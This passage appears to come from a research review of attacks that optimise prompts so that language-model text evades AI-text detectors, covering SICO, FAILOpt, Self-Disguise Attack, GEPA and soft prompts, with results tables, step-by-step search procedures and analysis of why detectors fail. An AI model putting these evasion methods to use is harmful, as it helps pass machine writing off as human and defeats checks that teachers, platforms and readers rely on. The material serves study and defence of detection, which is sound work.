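| | Detection rate | 91% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Reviews | AUROC | 0.925 | 0.455 | 0.465 |
| | Detection rate | 55% | 11% | 1.5% |

An operator who knew that all the machine-written academic texts came from the paraphrasing version could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.761. But the reversed detector would be almost useless against unaltered machine text, with an AUROC of 0.092.

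Attacks without detector feedback lowered the AUROC much less. On the same task, a plain request to paraphrase lowered it from 0.908 to 0.879, and a handwritten prompt that asked for less predictable words and more varied sentences lowered it to 0.852. DIPPER, a language model trained to paraphrase, lowered it to 0.736. Beating DIPPER would be weaker evidence of a strong attack today, because *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that DIPPER raises the AUROC of five of nine detectors, although all nine catch fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold.

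Building the paraphrasing prompt cost an average of $1.04 for academic writing, $1.08 for questions and $0.75 for reviews, over three runs per task. SICO also worked when Lu and colleagues used other detectors to guide the search. In academic writing, it lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.834 to 0.174 when the search used DetectGPT, and lowered the AUROC of the May 2023 version of GPTZero from 0.779 to 0.299 when the search used GPTZero.

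The choice of generator made a bigger difference. With the RoBERTa classifier as the search detector, the AUROC in academic writing fell to 0.157 with GPT-4 but only to 0.571 with WizardLM, an open model with 13 billion parameters. A more capable model may be better at copying a style from examples. On questions, though, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

### What optimisation adds to imitation

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of SICO mattered through an ablation, removing or replacing one component at a time. They used the paraphrasing version on academic writing and measured the AUROC of three detectors, of which only the RoBERTa classifier had guided the search.

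| Prompt | RoBERTa classifier | OpenAI's classifier | DetectGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.908 | 0.789 | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Unedited human examples | 0.918 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.863 |
| Full SICO | 0.239 | 0.488 | 0.149 | 0.292 |
| SICO without the description | 0.345 | 0.560 | 0.200 | 0.368 |
| SICO without examples | 0.598 | 0.621 | 0.560 | 0.593 |
| SICO without optimisation | 0.600 | 0.642 | 0.513 | 0.585 |

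Showing the generator real human writing didn't help the attacker. The average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.863, which Lu and colleagues take to mean that human examples made detection more accurate. But the rise may be chance, because with 200 texts on each side, an AUROC of about 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. The AUROC rose for all three detectors, but their agreement adds little evidence because they scored the same texts.

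Lu and colleagues suspect that human texts vary too much for the generator to learn what they have in common. The experiment's design suggests another explanation. Each example paired a machine-written continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph with the original paragraph, which usually contains different facts, so the pairs don't show the generator how to reword a text while keeping its content.

Removing the optimisation raised the average AUROC from 0.292 to 0.585, close to the 0.593 for a prompt with no examples. The paraphrased examples therefore barely helped until SICO had edited them using the detector's scores. The description alone lowered the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.593, partly because SICO had used the detector's scores to choose it from five candidates.

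Removing the description weakens the attack less when the optimised examples are present, by only 0.076. This figure understates the description's contribution, because SICO built the examples from paraphrases that the description had guided, and that influence remains after the description is removed.

The optimised style wasn't always one that people would recognise as human. SICO's version of an academic text about computer character codes contained the clause "the code's malleability was considered a paramount attribute". The search detector gave this version 0.00 and GPT-3.5's plainer original 0.99. An answer about exercise also scored low, at 0.05, but its style was very different, chatty and full of slang. The references that Shi and colleagues used were machine-written too, so neither method needed human prose in its final prompt.

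Later studies of imitation without detector feedback have had mixed results, and the benefit of human examples can depend heavily on the generator. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave generators five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of a sixth, then had them write the sixth in that writer's style. GPTZero classed fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's news articles, forum posts and blog posts as human, and 17% of its emails. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures ranged from 19% to 54%, compared with less than 2% when the prompt contained no examples.

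Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference, but the choice of examples sometimes mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues chose examples of about the same length as the target text, the average share of texts that passed as human rose from 11% to 52% for forum posts but fell from 37% to 24% for emails. A fixed rule for choosing examples can therefore make evasion less successful in some genres, whereas an attacker with detector scores can test which examples work.

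Imitation can evade detectors very well without their feedback if the generator learns from much more text. In a preregistered study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate celebrated authors from instructions and a few examples. Pangram flagged 97% of the results and GPTZero 91%. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, and the detection rates fell to 3% and 0%. The median cost was $81 per author, and the attacker needs the author's books and a generator that allows fine-tuning.

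The results of Ameen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with SICO's ablation. They used one human sample per prompt and no search, and the median QuillBot score of 991 texts fell from 100% to 0%. Among the 699 originals that scored at least 50%, the mean fell from 95% to 12%. But the study didn't compare this method with a plain request to rewrite the text, and the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals. The detector also wasn't very reliable, since it scored 269 of the machine-written originals below 20%. Copying explains only part of the fall, because even rewrites with little overlap averaged 15%.

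Scores depended heavily on whose writing was in the prompt. For ten of the 55 authors, every rewrite scored 0%, while for six others the mean stayed above 50%. Most of those six write explanatory prose about ideas, science or policy, while the authors with the lowest scores more often write personal or conversational prose. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may classify measured explanation as machine-like no matter who wrote it, but they haven't tested this. Such a tendency could also help explain the result of SICO's ablation, where the human examples were Wikipedia paragraphs.

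An attacker could choose human-written passages by detector score, just as Shi and colleagues choose machine-written ones. Lu and colleagues didn't test this in their ablation, which compares optimised machine text with unselected human text. The ablation shows that detector feedback made the examples much more effective, but not whether human passages chosen the same way would work as well or better.

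## Searching for written rules that lower the score

An attacker can give the generator a written list of style rules instead of example passages. Such a list is much shorter than SICO's eight examples, and people can read it, edit it or give it to another generator. But attackers usually don't know what a detector responds to, so it is hard to know which rules to write.

### Rules that people wrote by hand

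In 2023, people often tried to evade detectors by asking ChatGPT for more perplexity and more "burstiness", meaning more variation between sentences. This was reasonable because statistical detectors treat predictable text as machine-written. Fishchuk and Braun (2023), in *Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors*, tested the approach on 500-word argumentative essays by GPT-3.5. They used an older detector for GPT-2 text, OpenAI's five-band classifier and the 2023 version of Turnitin's detector, and converted all results to a scale from 0 to 1. Without any special request, the essays averaged 0.67, 0.77 and 0.75 on the three detectors, in that order.

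Fishchuk and Braun found that asking GPT-3.5 to regenerate an essay made no difference to detector scores, and neither did a long list of general style advice. They then wrote ten prompts about perplexity, burstiness or avoiding detection, and generated ten essays with each. Scores fell on all three detectors, but only when the prompt came in a second message, after GPT-3.5 had written an ordinary essay. Only the GPT-2 detector's average score dropped below 0.5. With ten essays per prompt, small differences between the prompts could easily be due to chance.

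Raising either of the two numerical settings that penalise repetition in GPT-3.5 worked better. This brought the scores of all three detectors below 0.5, although high values made the essays hard to read. More varied text therefore lowered the scores, but GPT-3.5 may not have been good at producing it on request. A model has no direct way to measure the perplexity of its own writing.

Hand-written rules can work better if they come from careful observation. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), experienced users explained how they recognised machine-written articles. The researchers compiled these explanations into a guidebook and asked o1-Pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would evade a detector that used the guidebook. The articles made many automatic detectors considerably less accurate, but as a group the experienced users still recognised them. Nobody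 used detector scores to choose the rules, so an automatic search has to beat a stronger baseline than the requests of 2023.

Contest results also suggest, though less clearly, that prompts written without a search have improved. In the Voight-Kampff contest, which Tommasel and Rodriguez entered in 2026, teams try to get machine text past other teams' detectors. According to *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), only one of four entries in 2024 did better than unmodified GPT-3.5, while the best result in 2025 was about 13 times the previous year's. The 2025 winners translated texts into Hindi and back, with an instruction to write imperfectly in the second translation. *UTS at ELOQUENT* credits the improvement to prompting and post-processing, because the same generators were available in both years. But the contest also gave detectors a harder task in 2025, which probably explains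 some of the increase.

### Turning differences into rules

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, automated the writing of rules. They wanted to test whether a detector relies on features that come from the few prompts behind its training data. Their method, FAILOpt (Feedback-based Adversarial Instruction List Optimization), needs tasks that people have already answered. It works as follows:

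1. The generator answers four tasks while following the current list of rules. In the first round there are no rules yet.
2. The generator compares its answers with the human ones and names ten general differences.
3. It turns each difference into a short rule. The attacker adds each rule separately to the current list, which gives ten candidate lists.
4. The generator completes a different set of tasks with each candidate list. The attacker keeps the two lists whose outputs the detector flags least often.
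5. The generator rewords the newest rule in these lists. The attacker tests the new wordings alongside the originals and again keeps the best two lists.
6. The search returns to step 1 with both lists. After six rounds, the attacker chooses the list with the fewest flagged outputs.

In every round, the generator compares human answers with new answers that follow the earlier rules. If the first rule makes the answers less formal, formality should no longer stand out as a difference, and the generator can look for another. SICO also asks the generator to describe human style, but it picks one of five descriptions and keeps all of it. FAILOpt tests each difference separately, so it can drop a false or useless observation from the prompt and keep a useful one.

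The rewording in step 5 comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a paper on general prompt optimisation. Rewording matters because two rules with the same meaning can affect a generator differently. Park and colleagues turn off the generator's randomness when it compares texts and converts differences into rules, but leave it on when it rewords rules and completes tasks.

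Unlike the search by Shi and colleagues, FAILOpt needs only yes-or-no verdicts from the detector, but it gets no guidance while the detector flags every answer. This could have been a serious problem on ELI5, where the detector gave unaltered answers from one version of GPT-3.5 an average score of 0.98. FAILOpt still made large gains there, so presumably at least one rule got some answers past the threshold early in the search.

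The search takes a fairly large number of detector queries. The first round produces ten candidate lists, and each of the other five produces 20, ten from each surviving list, for a total of 110 before any rewording. An attacker who tested every list on 50 tasks, as Shi and colleagues do, would need 5,500 queries, about twice as many as their search uses.

The 18 final lists that Park and colleagues collected contain 82 rules in total, an average of between four and five each. Since every round adds a rule, the best list often seems to have come from before the last round. Adding rules doesn't always help, perhaps because the generator then follows the earlier ones less closely.

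### The effect of changing the generator

Park and colleagues searched against the same RoBERTa classifier that Lu and colleagues used for most of their SICO searches. They had the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 answer ELI5 questions and continue news articles from XSum and Wikipedia articles from SQuAD. They tested each attack on 200 inputs per dataset and averaged the results over three runs. For each input, they cut the human text and both machine texts to the same length so that length wouldn't affect the comparison. The table shows the AUROC of the classifier they searched against.

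| Attack | March: ELI5 | March: XSum | March: SQuAD | June: ELI5 | June: XSum | June: SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.933 | 0.807 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.918 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases its own text | 0.893 | 0.636 | 0.831 | 0.955 | 0.853 | 0.897 |
| DIPPER | 0.923 | 0.807 | 0.848 | 0.931 | 0.802 | 0.828 |
| Search by Shi and colleagues | 0.896 | 0.405 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.881 |
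| SICO | 0.772 | 0.503 | 0.615 | 0.881 | 0.839 | 0.387 |
| FAILOpt | 0.782 | 0.649 | 0.883 | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.445 |

With the March version, FAILOpt wasn't the strongest attack on any dataset. On Wikipedia articles it did worse than asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase its own text. With the June version, FAILOpt was the strongest attack on questions and news, and only SICO did better on Wikipedia articles.

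The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. Among Wikipedia articles that the detector had originally flagged, FAILOpt got 19% past it with the March version and 91% with the June version. For questions, the figures were 47% and 96%.

Self-paraphrasing and the search by Shi and colleagues, however, were less effective with the June version on all three datasets, and SICO was less effective on two. One possible explanation is that the June version followed written rules more closely but was less likely to imitate examples. But Park and colleagues ran a separate search for each version, so the rules changed along with the generator. Separating the two effects would require testing each version with the rules found with the other.

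FAILOpt may also look better against SICO than it would have with SICO's original settings. Park and colleagues asked for answers of at least 300 words, which left less room in the prompt, so they gave SICO four examples instead of eight. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, SICO lowered the same detector's AUROC on Wikipedia continuations to 0.242, compared with 0.615 and 0.387 in the tests by Park and colleagues.

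These results come from 2023 generators and a detector trained on ChatGPT's early answers, so they give little idea of how FAILOpt would perform against a current detector. They show that its success can depend heavily on the generator. When a commercial provider updates its model, an attacker's list of rules may stop working or work better.

### Learning from texts that already pass

FAILOpt needs human answers to the same tasks, and recent texts collected as human-written may include machine writing. *Self-Disguise Attack* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by learning from machine texts that the detector has already classified as human.

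Their method uses one model to write texts and another to describe them. The writer completes requests one at a time, and the search detector checks each text. Once five texts have passed, the describer reads them and lists features of their sentence structure, grammar, style, punctuation and vocabulary, ignoring the topic. The list then goes into the writer's prompt as a description of human writing. After five more texts pass, the describer updates the list. The loop ends when the detector flags no more than two texts in two consecutive rounds. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen-max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in both roles.

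The describer receives only texts that passed. If both passing and failing texts use many short sentences, the describer may list short sentences as a feature even though they don't help. Unlike FAILOpt, the method doesn't compare several candidate descriptions and keep the best. It tests a description only by checking whether the writer fails less often in the next round.

It also needs some texts to pass before the describer can learn anything. This was easy in the experiment, because the detector flagged only 27% of Qwen-max's ordinary texts on the test requests. At that rate, the writer needs about seven attempts to collect five passing texts. It would need about 167 attempts against a detector that catches 97% of machine texts.

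A single set of rules can make all of a generator's texts sound alike, so Zhou and colleagues also put example texts in the prompt. They use the final rules to generate a text for each training request and store the texts that evade detection. RoBERTa converts each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a user makes a new request, the system finds the five stored requests with the closest vectors and adds their texts to the prompt alongside the rules. For a film review, the examples might be earlier film reviews.

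Zhou and colleagues turned the titles of 1,000 human texts in RAID into requests, such as one for the abstract of a paper with a given title. They used 600 for the search and 200 for the final test. The search detector was again the RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers. The table shows the share of test texts from each of three generators that it flagged.

| Method | Qwen-max | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
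|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27.0% | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| Rules only | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Retrieved examples only | 28.0% | 29.0% | 2.0% |
| Rules and retrieved examples | 21.5% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| SICO | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The full method made little difference for Qwen-max, the model used to find the rules. The fall from 27.0% to 21.5% is only about 1.3 standard errors with 200 texts in each group, so it could be chance. A plain paraphrase by GPT-3.5 did much better, at 8.0%. The rules were more effective for the two generators that weren't used in the search. Llama's fall from 38.5% to 11.5% is very unlikely to be chance, so rules found with one generator can work on another.

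Adding retrieved examples to the rules weakened the attack against the detector used in the search. For Llama, the share of flagged texts rose from 1.0% to 11.5%. But the combination slightly lowered the average detection rate across four detectors. Zhou and colleagues include the examples partly to make the texts more varied.

The search detector was also out of date. Even without an attack, it missed at least six in ten texts from these newer generators, so the rules had little room to improve evasion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the rules would work against a detector that catches nearly everything when there is no attack.

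### General prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for instructions that help a language model do a task better. In principle, an attacker could use one against a detector by replacing the task's score with the detector's. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that makes more use of written information than FAILOpt does.

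GEPA starts with one prompt and builds a pool of them. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool and tries it on a small batch of tasks. It records the model's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set of cases. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on this larger set.

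Agrawal and colleagues call the rewriting step reflection. It can produce a specific correction from a single failure, whereas a score alone shows only that something failed. A text detector usually returns just a label and a number, which is much less feedback than GEPA would get from a compiler or a marking scheme. GEPA's results on other tasks may therefore overstate how well it would do at evasion.

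GEPA also differs from FAILOpt in which candidates it develops further. FAILOpt uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates with the best overall results. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case and better on some. It then picks one at random, with a higher chance for prompts that are best on more cases. Here are three invented instructions with detector scores on four tasks, where lower is better for the attacker:

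| Instruction | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A beam search that keeps the two instructions with the lowest mean scores would keep A and B and drop C. GEPA would drop B, because it isn't the best on any task, and keep C, the only instruction that works well on task 4. It would pick A three times in four and C one time in four. C might contain a useful idea that the search would otherwise lose, whereas B is similar to A and slightly worse on most tasks.

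Agrawal and colleagues compared these ways of choosing with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks covering question answering, fact checking, following instructions and protecting private information. GEPA's method improved the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt. Always developing the prompt with the best average gained 6.1 points, and a beam search with four candidates gained 5.1. These results suggest that FAILOpt's beam search may not be the best choice, but the methods might rank differently when the score comes from a detector.

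Across six benchmarks, GEPA gained 9.6 points with the same model, while reinforcement learning that changed the model's weights gained 3.7. Reinforcement learning did better on one benchmark, problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GEPA ran the model between 1,839 and 7,051 times per benchmark, and reinforcement learning ran it 24,000 times. Prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

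GEPA's instructions also outperformed those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches for instructions and examples together. Agrawal and colleagues think this is mainly because newer models are better at following instructions. If so, written rules should also have become more effective for evasion relative to examples. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this in their experiment, where SICO's examples did about as well against the search detector as rules alone. But hardly any texts were still flagged for two of the three generators, which left little room for a difference to show.

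GEPA can also search for prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for an instruction that would lower GPT-5 Mini's results on AIME problems. The instruction couldn't contradict the task or leave out information needed to solve it. They developed it on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on the 30 problems from 2025, with five attempts at each. The share of correct answers fell from 76% to 10%.

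Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. The instruction mixed irrelevant trivia with a strict rule about how to present the answer, and GPT-5 Mini ended most responses by copying the rule's placeholder instead of filling in its answer. GEPA had found an instruction that caused responses to be marked wrong whether or not the model could solve the problems. A search against a detector could fail similarly, for example by finding an instruction that gets low scores because the output no longer answers the request. Shi and colleagues had to add a filter against copying for this reason.

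As of October 2026, no research paper seems to have used GEPA or another general prompt optimiser against a text detector. The closest published example is a tutorial from the software company LaunchDarkly, *Optimize an AI agent to sound human, judged by an AI detector*, which connects a prompt optimiser to a commercial detector. Researchers have instead used detector scores to train models. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a generator this way, and it learned to evade detection mainly by using simpler language, which is nearly the opposite of the popular advice from 2023 to ask for more complex and less predictable text.

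### Prompts made of numbers

Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?*, searched for a soft prompt instead of a written one. A language model converts every token it reads into a vector, and a soft prompt is a short series of additional vectors that the attacker places in front of the request. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words, so the attacker can adjust them by tiny amounts, which is impossible with a written rule.

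Kumarage and colleagues used eight such vectors. The generator writes a text, the detector returns the probability that it is human, and reinforcement learning adjusts the vectors to raise this probability. The generator's own weights stay the same. The training maximises

r(Y) − β log(π(Y|X) / π₀(Y|X))

where r(Y) rises with the detector's probability that text Y is human. π(Y|X) and π₀(Y|X) are the probabilities that the generator writes Y for task X with and without the soft prompt, and β sets the weight of the penalty, which serves the same purpose as the one that Nicks and colleagues used in fine-tuning.

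The experiments used four open generators (LLaMA, Falcon, GPT-NeoX and OPT) to produce news, essays and creative writing. One of the two detectors used in the search was OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, which Kumarage and colleagues had trained further on each generator's output. Its F1 score for machine texts fell from 0.90–0.99 to 0.52–0.55, whereas paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered it only to 0.80–0.86. The score of the other detector, DetectGPT, fell from 0.73–0.93 to 0.55–0.64.

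A detector can have an F1 score near 0.5 without guessing. If it made no false alarms, an F1 of 0.54 would mean that it caught 37% of the machine texts. The first detector was a more demanding test than a detector built for older models because it had seen each generator's writing in training.

This method requires much more access to the generator than a written rule does. Training uses only the detector's score, so the detector can remain a black box, but the attacker has to insert vectors into the generator and calculate how each one affects the output. Commercial models' interfaces usually accept only text, so Kumarage and colleagues could apply their method only to open models.

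Moving a soft prompt to another generator also takes work, because each model has its own vector space. Kumarage and colleagues trained a small neural network to translate the vectors from one model to another, again using the detector's score. After the transfer, the first detector's F1 scores were still low, at about 0.54 to 0.61. Zhou and colleagues moved their rules from Qwen-max to Llama and DeepSeek without further training, by putting the same text into the prompt. A detector's developers can also read written rules to see which features of the text changed, but they can learn little about this from eight vectors.

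## Why a changed instruction fools a detector

A list of rules shows how a text changed, but not why the change lowers the detector's score. There are three plausible explanations. The text may lose a prompt-specific shortcut, a feature that the detector relies on but that comes from the few prompts behind its training data. It may become statistically closer to human writing, which makes the task harder for every detector. Or it may become unlike anything in the detector's training data, human or machine, so that the detector has little basis for a verdict. The explanations predict different results when someone tries the same texts on other detectors or retrains the first one:

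| What the instruction does | Other detectors | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a prompt-specific shortcut | Still catch the text, unless they learned the same shortcut | Works, even against other attacks, if the new machine texts come from varied prompts |
| Brings the text closer to human writing | All do worse | Helps little, because there is less left to detect |
| Takes the text outside the training data | Depends on what each detector learned from | Works for the kinds of text added, but not for the next unfamiliar kind |

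An instruction can have several of these effects at once, and much of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

### Losing a shortcut

The argument of Park and colleagues for the shortcut explanation runs as follows:

1. Developers usually collect human and machine answers to the same questions, and they generate all the machine answers for a task with one prompt or a handful.
2. Recent generators follow instructions closely, so a different prompt would have produced answers with different features.
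3. A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, including features that only the chosen prompt produces.
4. An instruction that removes those features can therefore get a text past the classifier, even if other signs of machine writing remain.

An image classifier can make a similar mistake if every cow in its training photographs stands on grass. The RoBERTa classifier that Park and colleagues attacked was trained on HC3, a 2023 collection of human and ChatGPT answers, about 80% of them to ELI5 questions.

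*How You Prompt Matters!* (Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) had already shown that instructions can affect detection even when they aren't meant to evade it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote school essays, 500 for each instruction. One instruction was plain, and eleven others each added an ordinary requirement, such as correct grammar or a clear position. One trained classifier's F1 score on GPT-4's essays had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the twelve instructions, compared with 1.1 points when GPT-4 followed the plain instruction twelve times and 2.4 when it followed twelve rewordings of that instruction. Across all generators and detectors, the largest drop in F1 score from a single requirement was 40.3 points. Requests for professional vocabulary and for varied wording had the largest effects.

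The effect also depended on how well the generator followed instructions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the added requirements in 87% of the essays that Koike and colleagues checked. Davinci-002, a GPT-3 model not trained to follow instructions, met them in 49%, and its standard deviation was at most 1.4 points with any detector. This supports the second step of the argument. Another detector in the study, GPT-3.5 with ten labelled essays in its prompt, gives some support to the third step. It hadn't been trained on a fixed-prompt collection, and its results varied by little more than a point.

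However, professional vocabulary also uses rarer words, which make a text less predictable. Koike and colleagues couldn't test statistical detectors because OpenAI didn't publish its models' word probabilities. Their results therefore can't show whether a detector is fooled because it loses a shortcut or because the text changes more generally.

The HC3 paper described human answers as more diverse, subjective, casual and emotional than ChatGPT's. Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 394 of the HC3 questions with and without a description of one of these traits in the prompt, then asked GPT-4 which answer matched the trait better. GPT-4 preferred the answer written with the description in 94% of cases for casualness and 77% for diversity, but in fewer than half for subjectivity and emotionality. ChatGPT's formal tone in HC3 therefore came largely from the prompt, and a different request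 would have removed it.

Park and colleagues point out that many of FAILOpt's final rules, such as those asking for humour or informal language, match the differences between human and machine answers that HC3's creators described. This match doesn't show that the classifier relied on formality. FAILOpt gets all its candidate rules by comparing human and machine answers, so it would probably produce rules like these even if the classifier ignored tone. Retraining gives better evidence for the shortcut explanation, because adding texts from a single FAILOpt prompt also helped the classifier recognise texts from other attacks, as that explanation predicts.

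With the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, FAILOpt's rules also lowered the AUROC of a simple perplexity detector on ELI5 questions from 0.97 to 0.56, a larger fall than the classifier's. A perplexity detector doesn't learn from labelled texts, so a shortcut learned from HC3 can't explain this fall. The rules must also have made the answers less predictable, which would affect many detectors.

### Getting closer to human writing

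Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* how well any detector could do if machine text came close to human text. They measured closeness by the total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

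The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so at every threshold the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.2 and the operator tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts. The same inequality limits the AUROC. On a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate, the best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. It cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV off the corner of the unit square, so the area under it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Multiplying this out gives the bound in its published form:

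AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An attack that really brought machine text this close to human text would defeat every detector, including those the attacker never queried, and retraining couldn't raise the ceiling.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023) argues in reply that a defender often has more than one text by the same author. A social media account, for example, may contain hundreds of posts. Small differences add up across texts, so the TV between collections is larger than between single texts and approaches 1 as the collections grow. The bound still holds, but with the larger TV.

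Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2. A detector that looks for the phrase in one text has an AUROC of 0.60. If it counts how many of 25 independent texts by the same author contain the phrase, the AUROC is about 0.93, and with 100 texts it is above 0.99. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

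This helps a platform that looks for automated accounts much more than a teacher with one essay. The calculation assumes that all the texts come from the same source, but a student may write some essays alone and generate others. The best possible detector also depends on how often each kind of author would write each text, which a defender who has never seen the attacker's instruction doesn't know.

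Neither the bound nor the reply shows how close machine text is to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced generators come closer. They couldn't measure TV for real texts because there are too many possible ones, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared short sequences of groups. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text. But OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, only to continue text, and companies have since trained their models further to act as assistants.

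Detection results suggest that ordinary machine text is still far from human text. The best detectors in the 2026 tests by Desai and colleagues caught 97% of machine texts with almost no false positives, so the inequality above implies that TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. FAILOpt's texts from the June version of GPT-3.5 were hard for Park and colleagues' original classifier to recognise, but they were still very different from human writing. After retraining, the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.99 or more on them, which implies that TV on those test sets was at least 0.85.

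Changing the generator may bring text closer to human writing than changing the instruction does. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared assistant models with base models, which have learned only to continue text and haven't been trained as assistants. They took 256 human and 256 machine passages from two public collections and kept the first sentence of each. The base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, each wrote one continuation per sentence. GPTZero and Pangram then scored the continuations without the opening sentences. The table shows the average probability of human authorship that the detectors gave Llama's continuations of human sentences.

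| Generator | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, assistant version | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen and for machine-written opening sentences. The result is unlikely to come from base models reciting memorised human text, since memorised passages would rarely follow a machine-written sentence. After Xu and colleagues trained the assistant versions further on ordinary web text, without any feedback from a detector, the models' continuations regained much of their lost human-likeness.

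Xu and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond mainly to traces of assistant training. This fits the idea that text evades detection by being closer to human writing, since base models learn almost entirely from human text. It also fits a broader version of the shortcut explanation. A detector whose machine examples come mostly from assistants may learn to recognise assistants rather than machine writing in general. Training a detector on plenty of base-model text would help decide between the two explanations, because the detector should still fail if that text is really close to human writing. Xu and colleagues leave open whether current kinds of detector can reliably identify text from base models.

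The study concerns the choice of model, and no instruction can undo an assistant's training. But an instruction might suppress some traces of that training, such as a formal tone or a tidy structure, which would explain why some rules work against several detectors at once.

### Leaving the detector's training data

A text can also evade a detector without resembling typical human writing. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu looked for instructions that would still work after a detector's owner had retrained it on earlier attacks. They used four generators, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to write 1,320 texts, some with plain prompts and some with methods from the 2025 contest. They then trained a RoBERTa classifier on these texts and the contest's human texts. They measured the fool rate, the share of machine texts that a detector classifies as human.

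The winning method of 2025 translated text into another language and back, with a request to write imperfectly. Against a classifier trained only on the contest's own data, its fool rate was between 0.57 and 0.99, depending on the generator. Against the retrained classifier, the rate was 0.025 or less for all four generators, even though the version that scored each text hadn't seen that text's genre in training.

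Galat and Rizoiu then tried instructions that changed the whole writing style. The next table shows fool rates for Claude Opus on 20 topics. The last column is for a detector whose human-written training texts also included about 1,000 passages from books published before 1919.

| Instruction | Contest data only | Retrained on 2025 methods | Retrained, with historical prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and back, write imperfectly | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
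| Write like an early 20th-century novel | 0.15 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
| Match a period-style passage by Claude | 0.57 | 0.798 | 0.846 |
| Match human passages from the detector's training data | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Before adding the historical prose to the detector's training data, Galat and Rizoiu predicted that it would lower the fool rate of Claude's own period-style passages from 0.798 to 0.20 or less. The rate rose to 0.846 instead. With only 20 topics, the rise may be chance, but the prediction clearly failed. They suggest that the new texts widened the range of styles the detector accepts as human without teaching it to tell real period prose from imitations. All the period prose in the training data was labelled "human", so the detector may have learned to treat old-fashioned style as a sign of human writing. A fairer test of retraining would also train the detector on machine-written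 period prose, labelled as such.

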